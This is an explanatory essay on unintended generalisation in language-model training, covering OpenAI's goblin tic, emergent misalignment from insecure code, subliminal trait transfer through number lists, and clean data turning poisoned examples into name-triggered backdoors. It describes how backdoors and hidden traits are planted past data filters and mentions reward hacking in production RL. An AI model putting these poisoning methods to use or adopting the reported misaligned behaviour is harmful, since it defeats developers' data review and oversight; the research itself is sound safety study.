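A language model uses the same weights for every request, so when developers train it to handle one kind of request differently, they also alter the weights behind all its other replies. The training data may include nothing to keep those replies from changing. In April 2026, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of this happening in its own products.

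### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit through several generations of models. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and the company checked its replies for verbal tics. "Goblin" had become 175% more common and "gremlin" 52% more common, which did not seem alarming at the time. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that most mentions of "goblin" came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. This option added a system prompt asking for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

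The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train the model in the Nerdy personality, with a reward meant to encourage its playful style, and had unknowingly rewarded the creature words too. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs for the same training task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward tended to be higher for outputs containing either word.

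A third of the mentions came in replies without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward never applied. OpenAI tracked the habit during training and found that it grew by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions doubled from 10% to 20% of replies with the prompt, they might double from 0.1% to 0.2% without it. The unwritten assumption was that a habit rewarded under one prompt would appear only under that prompt. As in the example of the two thermometers, training determined the behaviour in only one of the two situations.

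Developers often fine-tune models on replies that a model has already written, which could spread the habit further. In OpenAI's account, the reward made creature metaphors more common, some replies containing them went into the fine-tuning data, and training on those replies made the model more likely to use the words again. After the first round, this loop can continue without the reward or the prompt, because a reply that mentions a goblin has the same effect on the weights whatever led the earlier model to write it. OpenAI found many such replies in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and it also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics.

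OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It launched without a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI added a prompt instruction to suppress these mentions, which changed the model's input but not its weights.

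The evidence that the reward encouraged goblin mentions is good, because the comparison held the task fixed, but the evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy to everything else is weaker. OpenAI does not report a training run without the reward, so some other cause could have raised the rate of mentions both under Nerdy and elsewhere. The drop in mentions after OpenAI retired Nerdy doesn't settle whether the habit spread, because Nerdy responses contained two thirds of the mentions, and removing them would cut the total by about that much even if nothing had spread.

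### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples produces harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with some code, and the reply is code with a security flaw and nothing else. For example, one function copies a file but also gives everybody on the computer full access to the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of held-out tasks, while the original GPT-4o rarely did.

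The researchers then asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and for coherence, so that incoherent answers would not count as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original never did. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or argued that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. These rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the figure for GPT-4o was 6% on a wider set of 48 questions.

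Three comparisons help to narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code for the same requests did not become misaligned in this way. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not either, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. The third comparison is the most informative. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the user's message to ask for it explicitly, for instance as teaching material, and the broad misalignment did not appear. The flawed code was the same, but only the original examples showed an assistant betraying a user who wanted help. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters, not just their content.

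Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause misalignment. The same team had a model with an "evil" system prompt continue sequences of numbers, then removed the prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences, which often contained numbers such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, mostly to questions that looked like the number tasks. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect, called subliminal learning, in which number sequences produced misalignment even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of Python code. Asking for this format even exposed misalignment in models that had seemed unaffected, a pattern known as conditional misalignment.

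Stopping training early does not look like a remedy for the misalignment. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code began to differ in misalignment after about 40 training steps, and by then they already wrote code differently. Safety training does not explain the effect, since fine-tuning on insecure code also affected a model that had never had any. That model answered every question with code, so Betley and colleagues had to embed their questions in a web application. They warn that insecure code and misalignment are hard to tell apart in that setting, for example when the model writes a script that displays "join my cult".

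Most of the datasets in this field come from language models, so some artefact of machine-written text might cause the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this with human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most downvoted answers made models broadly misaligned, and training on the most upvoted ones did too, though to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers do not imply a malicious author, so at least some of the misalignment may come from further training itself weakening the effects of safety training.

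### A persona that was there beforehand

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains the effect through personas. Pretraining text comes from many sorts of people, and a model learns to write like all of them. On this account, the easiest way to make a model produce sabotaged code is to make it write more like a character who would sabotage code. That character would also give bad advice about marriage and money, so the model starts to do the same.

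Researchers look for a persona in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an output. The activations at each layer can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A trait can correspond to a direction in that space, and moving the point in that direction strengthens the trait. OpenAI reported a direction that controls emergent misalignment.

Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any bad training had taken place. He fed the model the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. From many such differences in the model's 5,120-dimensional activations, he extracted four main directions for each of four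 subjects, including code. The sets of directions for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

If the columns of a matrix $U$ are such directions, at right angles to each other and of length one, then projecting them out of the activations $h$ means replacing

$$h \leftarrow h - UU^{\top}h$$

so that nothing is left along them. Nadaf did this throughout a fine-tuning run on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. He also did the reverse, adding the persona direction to the original model without any fine-tuning. As he increased the dose, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4%, and a random direction of the same size had no effect.

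The fall to zero is less decisive than it looks, because the fine-tuned model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, with its score for that behaviour falling from 0.902 to 0.000. An intervention that stops a model from learning a behaviour will also stop that behaviour from spreading to other tasks. Nadaf built the injected direction from prompts about reckless speakers, so it is not very surprising that adding it produces reckless answers, and this result doesn't show that fine-tuning works through the same direction. When he projected the directions out of a model that was already misaligned, only about a third of the misalignment disappeared.

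The result of the teaching-material comparison also did not carry over to Nadaf's runs, where copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and copies trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. He did find a small difference in the expected direction in the first training step. If a step changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta w$, a quantity $M(w)$ changes by about $\nabla M \cdot \Delta w$. Nadaf took $M$ to be how strongly the model prefers a misaligned answer to an aligned one on an unrelated question. The first step on insecure code raised $M$ more than the first step on the educational version for 69% of the question groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect that the two had in common. Relative to its size, a first step on harmless chat raised $M$ even more than one on insecure code. Implied intent therefore seems unlikely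 to be the main cause at that stage.

Other findings complicate the idea that a bad character takes over the model. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating them can make the models behave well again. For many of these features, suppressing them in the original model caused little misalignment. Losing a good character and gaining a bad one may therefore be partly separate processes.

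### Generalisation by similarity

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that none of this needs a persona, because the effects of any training, good or bad, spread to inputs that the model represents in a similar way. They took 822 real user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine distance between each prompt's activations and the average activations for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, a judge model scored the answers for "evilness". Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness score. The correlation was close to zero for the models before fine-tuning.

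That number makes the theory look somewhat stronger than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer with the best result. Both choices tend to strengthen a correlation, although the pattern did hold across many layers. Zhang and colleagues worked with individual questions and found that activations recorded before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later alignment scores. Li and colleagues also found that distance had almost no relation to the effects of small changes to the prompts. Adding a few random tokens barely alters what a question means, but it could greatly change how evil the answer was.

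As this account would suggest, changing the format of the training data without changing its content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. For instance, bad medical advice caused less misalignment when the researchers rewrote it as Python functions, which look less like ordinary questions.

Li and colleagues also challenge the idea of a common misalignment direction. In one Olmo model, the directions extracted after training on medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but the medical and insecure-code directions were nearly unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. By contrast, Arturi, Zhang and colleagues had found in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (2025) that different narrow tasks change the weights in much the same directions. Nadaf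 also reports strong agreement among three misaligned models, but they were trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Li and colleagues would expect those models to agree because their training data share a format.

Li and colleagues used prompts alone to make ordinary models behave badly, so they could test their explanation against the persona one. They reasoned that if fine-tuning only switched on an evil persona, prompting and fine-tuning should show the same relation between distance and evilness.

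| Source of the harmful answers | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 |
| a system prompt asking for evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 |
| eight evil answers placed in the prompt | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 |

Results from three of the four models support them, but in Olmo the evil system prompt gave practically the same correlation as fine-tuning. Even if all four models had agreed, the results would still be consistent with a persona that becomes more active the more an input resembles the training data.

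Similarity alone also cannot explain the secure-code comparison. The secure and insecure datasets contain the same requests, so every test question is equally similar to both, yet only training on the insecure one makes the model malicious. Similarity to the training requests helps predict where behaviour will change, but the replies must determine how it changes, which is what the persona account is meant to explain.

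### Overlapping features

A more mechanical explanation starts from the fact that a model seems to represent more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of 5,120 dimensions has room for at most 5,120 directions at right angles to each other, so any further features must overlap with existing ones. Researchers call this superposition. If features $i$ and $j$ have directions $v_i$ and $v_j$ of length one, and fine-tuning adds an amount $\delta$ along $v_i$, then the reading for feature $j$ changes as well:

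$$\Delta_j = \delta\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

When features $i$ and $j$ are 60 degrees apart, $j$ moves half as far as $i$, although no training example involved $j$. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) reports that Minegishi and colleagues (2026) attribute emergent misalignment to this kind of interference. Correlations in the training data affect which features interfere, so features that often occur together, such as sabotage and cruelty, could end up close enough that moving one also moves the other.

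The measurements by Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and unrelated test prompts in similar directions, and the shifts tended to be more alike when the two sets of activations had overlapped more before training. But the explanation based on similar representations predicts the same result. The persona account is also similar, because its supporters use "persona" to mean something close to a cluster of features that move together and that occur together in the writing of malicious people.

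Nadaf tried to distinguish between the two explanations by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one. If the model treats its examples as evidence about a character, bad advice on four subjects should be stronger evidence than bad advice on one. If the broad effect is only a by-product of separate changes to the weights, the mixture should do no more than those changes combined. The mixture did more by one measure and less by another. The rates of misaligned answers were 27% for the mixture and 15% on average for single subjects, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.15$).

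None of these accounts yet explains why models don't learn only the narrow lesson. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report that models can learn to misbehave on one subject only, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. They also report that experts in a preregistered survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate in several ways during one fine-tuning task, looking for a solution with less broad misalignment, but found none that fitted the training data as well. So gradient descent appears to be biased towards some of the solutions that fit the data, much as it was in the linear models.

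### Measurements too different to compare

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that existing studies do not provide enough evidence to choose between the explanations. The studies behind each explanation used their own mix of models, data, training settings and code, and any of these may account for conflicting results. Their benchmark, EMERGE, fine-tunes eight open models on the same 13 datasets, with harmless versions of 12 of those datasets for comparison. It measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and excludes test questions on the subject of the training data.

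The usual eight questions missed many differences between models. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on those questions, 68% differed substantially on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions but a clear increase in discrimination. These varied profiles are hard to explain by a single, general bad persona, although a model could have several bad personas that different datasets strengthen.

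EMERGE also casts doubt on Betley and colleagues' conclusion, from comparing versions of GPT, that more capable models are more vulnerable. Its score is the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible increase. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Llama-3.3-70B 0.306, but the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.079 and 0.001. Domingues and colleagues caution that their fine-tuning method reaches only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, which may explain its near-zero score. They also trained each combination with only one random seed. EMERGE provides the common conditions needed to test the explanations, but nobody has yet used it to do so.

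### From economics to ideology

Training on a narrow task can change behaviour on other subjects even when the data is harmless. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, with answers that leaned right, leaned left or were meant to be balanced. The answers were dry, academic and factually defensible, and they passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data. The researchers then asked about subjects absent from the training data, including criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. A judge model placed each reply on a left–right scale from 0 to 1. On average, the right-leaning model moved 0.19 to the right and the left-leaning one 0.17 to the left, while answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly moved. The model trained on answers meant to be balanced also ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1.

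More ordinary datasets had similar effects. Training on fifty workplace-advice answers that emphasised diversity and inclusion shifted the model's politics 90% as far as training on left-leaning economics did. Models trained on data expressing a fondness for country music scored 0.65 on a scale of extremity when asked leading questions about hard-right views, compared with 0.09 for the original model.

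Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with showing the original model five of the training examples in its prompt. On economics, the prompt examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects, they usually produced a shift in the same direction, but a much smaller one. The associations between economic and social opinions were therefore already in the model to some extent, and fine-tuning amplified them. The researchers suggest that the model infers an identity from the examples and applies it elsewhere, though they leave the cause open.

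One of their results suggests that identity is not the whole explanation. They asked the models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. Models trained on right-leaning economics chose right, clockwise or starboard about 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model and about 41% for models trained on left-leaning economics. A model playing a conservative economist would have no particular reason to turn right at a fork. The overlap between the political and physical senses of "right" and "left" is a simpler explanation, and it fits the interference account better than the persona one.

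The size of the political shift is uncertain. On OpinionsQA, an outside test that needs no judge model, the partisan score moved from 0.05 to just 0.01 after right-leaning training and 0.07 after left-leaning training. In the smaller Gemma-3 model, the average shifts were 0.04 and 0.09. Graham and colleagues also tried a scientific version, training a model on accurate food-safety answers written in the voice of a wellness magazine. That model contradicted dangerous delusions less often, but its neutral control answers shifted as much as its answers about science, so the judge model's scores may partly reflect the tone.

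### Is narrow fine-tuning a fair test?

All these experiments train a model on only one kind of example. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, argue that this may be an unrealistic stand-in for the broader training that produces a chatbot. They compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of the originals on the first few tokens of random web text. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking, for example, the difference pointed to words like "culinary", and adding more of it made the model write about cakes in reply to unrelated requests.

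Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. When every training example shares one concept, a constant push towards that concept reduces the loss, and the model sees no examples from which it could learn when to switch the push off. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes made the fine-tuning less effective. If emergent misalignment comes from the same constant push, the effect should be weaker in a company's main training, which covers many tasks at once.

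There is some evidence that diluting the training data with other examples reduces its effect on other behaviour, though how much seems to depend on what the data teaches. Betley and colleagues cite another team's finding that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before misalignment emerged. When Graham and colleagues mixed their economics data with an equal amount of general-purpose data, the right-leaning model kept a significant shift on only 2 of 10 subjects, while the left-leaning model kept one on all 10, at about half the original size.

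The objection does not apply to many users of the technology, because they do narrow fine-tuning themselves. A company that adapts a chatbot with fifty pages of its own workplace advice is running something close to Graham's experiment. The objection does apply to conclusions about how large developers train their main models, but the goblin case partly answers it. OpenAI's production training mixed many tasks and rewards, and the Nerdy reward covered only one condition, yet the habit of mentioning goblins still turned up elsewhere. Dilution may have failed because the rest of the training did little to discourage that habit, whereas a mixture that includes secure code works directly against a habit of writing insecure code.

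But in the goblin case, a model that learned to mention creatures in playful replies began mentioning them in other replies too, so the same behaviour spread to new contexts. In emergent misalignment, training on flawed code leads to a different behaviour, such as praising Nazis. The goblin case also involved a loop of reused outputs, which the fine-tuning experiments lack and which may explain much of the habit's persistence. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, is a closer match. Domingues and colleagues cite it as evidence that emergent misalignment can arise in production reinforcement learning when a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored.

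## Can reading a dataset show what a model will learn from it?

Anyone who read the insecure code behind emergent misalignment could at least have seen that it was bad. Developers rely on harmful examples being recognisable when they use keyword lists, other models or human reviewers to filter training data. This filtering assumes that an example's effect on a model depends on its visible content, and that a reviewer can judge an example without considering the rest of the dataset. Developers rarely write these assumptions down, and researchers have found cases where each is false.

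### Owls in number lists

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a model can learn to prefer owls from lists of numbers. They used a system prompt to make a "teacher" model love owls, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a "student", the same model without the prompt, on the rest. When asked its favourite animal, the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning. The effect also appeared with computer code and worked solutions to maths problems, and a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment. *Nature* published the full paper in April 2026.

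Nobody has found anything about owls in the lists. Cloud and colleagues had language models examine the lists for the trait, and also tried putting lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them, but neither method revealed it. The student also generally has to start from the same model as the teacher to learn the trait. It did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they apparently share a starting point. This suggests that the lists don't contain a code for "owl", because a model from another family should be able to learn that too.

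Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that makes this less mysterious. The idea is easiest to see in a linear model like the one for the two thermometers, whose output is $w \cdot x$. Teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher then learns something that changes its weights by $\Delta_T$. The student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's output on an input $x$, which can be anything. Their outputs differ by $x \cdot \Delta_T$, so the student's step is $\Delta_S = \eta\,(x \cdot \Delta_T)\,x$, and

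$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,(x \cdot \Delta_T)^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. For example, if $\Delta_T = (0.2, -0.1)$, $x = (1, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the student moves by (0.01, 0.01) and the dot product of the two moves is 0.001. The theorem extends this to deep networks when the steps are small enough, because outputs then change almost linearly with the weights. If the student and teacher had started from different weights, the gap between their outputs would also reflect that difference, and the dot product could be negative.

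In one demonstration, a student network learned to classify handwritten digits without seeing any, only by matching some extra outputs of its teacher on images of random noise. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this setting the two networks need compatible output layers but not closely matched starting weights, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

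The theorem doesn't quite cover the owl experiment, because the prompted teacher has the same weights as the student, and the student trains for many steps on sampled text instead of taking one small step towards the teacher's numerical outputs. Favourite animals are also very simple traits, which Cloud and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, according to Nature Asia (2026).

### Faithful paraphrases and bare scores

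In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used ordinary sentences because few developers train chatbots on random numbers. They prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love one animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. Another model scored the paraphrases for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95 for training. A student trained on 10,000 paraphrases from a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on paraphrases from an unprompted teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

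The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences attacking dolphins, for instance as bullies of other sea creatures. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Hostile sentences about eagles raised the preference for eagles by 12.8 points. Further checks found softened or reversed hostility in only 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases, so softened wording does not seem to be the reason.

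The content had little effect on its own, so the result doesn't show that the hidden signal overpowered it. When an unprompted teacher paraphrased the same attacks, its student chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the original model, a difference that could be chance. Gisler and colleagues note that hostile content might block the preference in a task that requires the model to express opinions. Still, a reviewer who read ten thousand attacks on dolphins would be unlikely to predict that training on them would make a model like dolphins more.

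A trait can even reach a student that never trains on a teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of numbers or invented words, which a judge model with a favourite animal then scored. The students learned only from their own lists and the judge's scores. When Kim and Choi paired students whose judges preferred different animals, they established in 17 of 48 settings that the students' preferences moved apart in the direction of their judges'. The movements were small, and in several settings the students' actual choices hardly changed. For scale, a transfer score of 0.035 means that the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differs by about 7% between the students. But a reviewer would have even less to find in the data than in the owl experiment, because the student wrote all of the text.

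### What the student picks up

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on activations in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations, like the one Nadaf used for the reckless persona. Blank and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You love cats" has much the same effect on the teacher as adding a single steering vector, and that fine-tuning gives the student a similar vector. When they reset the student's activations along this direction to their original values, over half of the cat-loving behaviour disappeared.

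Adding a vector to a model changes everything it writes, including its choices between equally acceptable random numbers. A filter can remove mentions of cats but not these small shifts, and a student with the same weights can reproduce the shifts by learning the vector. This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, there was a correlation of 0.75 between how well the vector worked when added directly to the model and how well the preference passed to a student. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and those preferences didn't transfer.

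The shifts in the numbers could in principle be meaningful. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats supposedly have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student. If the transfer depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have blurred them and weakened it. Instead, the noise strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. This suggests the signal comes largely from accidental connections in the weights, which a human reader has no way of knowing.

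Unlike Blank and colleagues, Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitate a steering vector only if the researchers biased the teacher with a vector rather than a system prompt. The two groups constructed their vectors differently, which may explain the conflict. Blank and colleagues compared activations with and without the teacher's own system prompt, while Hadley and Gultepe used requests such as "Tell me about cats".

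### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Most of the experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each large matrix of weights $W_0$ alone and trains two thin matrices whose product, apart from a scaling constant, is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The rank is the number of columns in $B$. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

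*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that subliminal learning in a Qwen model grew with LoRA rank and then shrank. Student models whose teacher favoured wolves chose wolves 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and Blank and colleagues report the same for three models.

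The effect also depended heavily on context. The rank-32 student chose wolves 50.4% of the time when the test used the same default system prompt as the training, but 12.9% of the time with an empty system prompt. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues also describe the effect as fragile in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*. They trace it to the 5% to 18% of tokens that teachers with different preferences would have written differently, and find that rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppresses it.

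Two papers from November 2026 reply to the claim about LoRA. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of a Gemma model on number lists from a German-speaking teacher, and it learned to answer in German in all nine runs. It later stopped in six of them, but in none of nine comparable LoRA runs. The learning rates differed, however, so LoRA may not explain the difference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the effect barely weakened at high ranks in Qwen3-VL. Training raised the log-probability of the trait's answers by an average of 3.87 at rank 8 (about 48 times as likely) and 3.42 at rank 256 (about 31 times). Fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher also produced cats more often than the original model.

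"Artefact" therefore seems too strong a word, especially since the digit experiment didn't use LoRA. But Nief and colleagues are right that the effect is unreliable in open models. The strongest results come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. Even an effect confined to LoRA would matter to many companies that fine-tune models, because LoRA is very common.

Whether a model acquires the trait also depends on the optimiser. Blank and colleagues found that language models acquired it when trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent, even though both methods fitted the data about equally well. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from the lists alone whether a model trained on them will acquire the trait.

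### German for Michael

Clarke and colleagues also found that an example's effect can depend on the other examples in the dataset. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. They kept only correctly formatted number lists, so the data contained no German. A student model trained on 5,000 of these "poisoned" lists never answered in German, whether or not a question mentioned Michael.

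The researchers then added "clean" lists, which the same model had written for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. With 100,000 clean lists added to the same 5,000 poisoned ones, the student answered in German for 72.0% of prompts naming Michael and 0% of the others. Training for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so the extra training time doesn't explain the result. Even twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4.0% of answers.

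Data poisoning usually means planting harmful examples in a dataset, and one would expect clean data to dilute them. Here dilution created a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in data without a hidden signal:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Behaviour tested with the trigger | Poisoned only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
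| 600 obsolete bird names, given to Michael | 20,000 current bird names, given to others | writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| answers that cheat a grading script, with a system prompt asking for this | honest answers with an ordinary system prompt | misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | 9,000 digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, labelled correctly | calling a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

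The first two rows are for Qwen3-8B and the third is for a small image classifier. The cheating example is the most worrying because developers sometimes add such a system prompt on purpose, hoping the model will connect the cheating with the request and behave well when the request is absent. In the mixed run, the model behaved normally under an ordinary prompt, with 4.5% of its answers misaligned, but the protective prompt had become a trigger for misaligned answers.

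### Why clean data can strengthen poison

The student has the same problem as the model with two thermometers. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the data doesn't determine which of them goes with German. Clean lists separate the two because they contain the task without the name or the trait, as a reading of (1, 0) would separate the thermometers.

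Clarke and colleagues turn this into a regression model. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned examples. The student attributes a part $b_{\text{task}}$ of it to the task and a part $b_{\text{trig}}$ to the trigger. Leaving out random noise, training chooses the two parts to minimise

$$n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

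There are $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples. The number $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The last two terms represent the student's tendency to stay close to the original model. They have the same effect as $a$ extra examples of the task alone and $c$ of the trigger alone, all without the trait. Clarke and colleagues assume that $c$ is much larger than $a$, because a name is a small part of the prompt and the weights attached to it have to change more to produce the same effect.

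Setting the derivatives to zero gives $c\,b_{\text{trig}} = (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}$. The fraction of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger, $L = b_{\text{trig}}/\theta$, is then

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

If $a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$ and $n_p = 5{,}000$, then without clean data the task gets 30 times as much credit as the name, and $L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30)$, or about 0.03. An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the name but not the number task, so the student's answer shows almost no effect. Adding 100,000 clean examples with $q = 1$ raises $L$ to $1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015)$, or about 0.76, but if the added data is unrelated ($q = 0$), $L$ stays at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data can raise $L$ above $1/(1 + 15)$, or about 0.06.

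The closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72% is a coincidence, because the constants are illustrative and $L$ is a share of the trait's strength, not of the answers. The evidence for the model is that it matches the pattern of results. Removing the names from all the examples reduced German answers to 0%, as did replacing the clean lists with general instructions. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the backdoor, even with 100,000 clean ones.

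Measurements of the students' activations are also consistent with this. For comparison, the German system prompt shifts the original model's activations by 736. In a student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, the activations moved towards German by 100 on prompts with Michael and 51 on prompts with other names, too little to change its answers. In the mixed student, they moved towards German by 600 on prompts with Michael, and on prompts with other names they moved almost at right angles to the German direction.

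Some results contradict the formula. With poisoned data alone, it keeps $L$ below $a/(a + c)$, about 0.03 here, however many examples there are. Yet 50,000 poisoned lists were enough to teach a Gemma model to answer in German without any clean data. In another experiment, a teacher trained to be misaligned for Michael passed this on at a rate of 70% with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists, but only 26% with 150,000 of each. With the constants above, the formula wrongly gives a lower value for the first mixture (0.75) than for the second (0.98). It also doesn't account for the optimiser, although plain gradient descent never produced German answers here either.

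The experiments have limits too. The language models were small, the researchers built the poisoned data themselves, and all but one of the language-model tests used LoRA. The judge model that detected 19th-century writing was lenient. The researchers found no such strengthening with a dataset of risky financial advice, because the poisoned examples already caused misalignment without any clean data.

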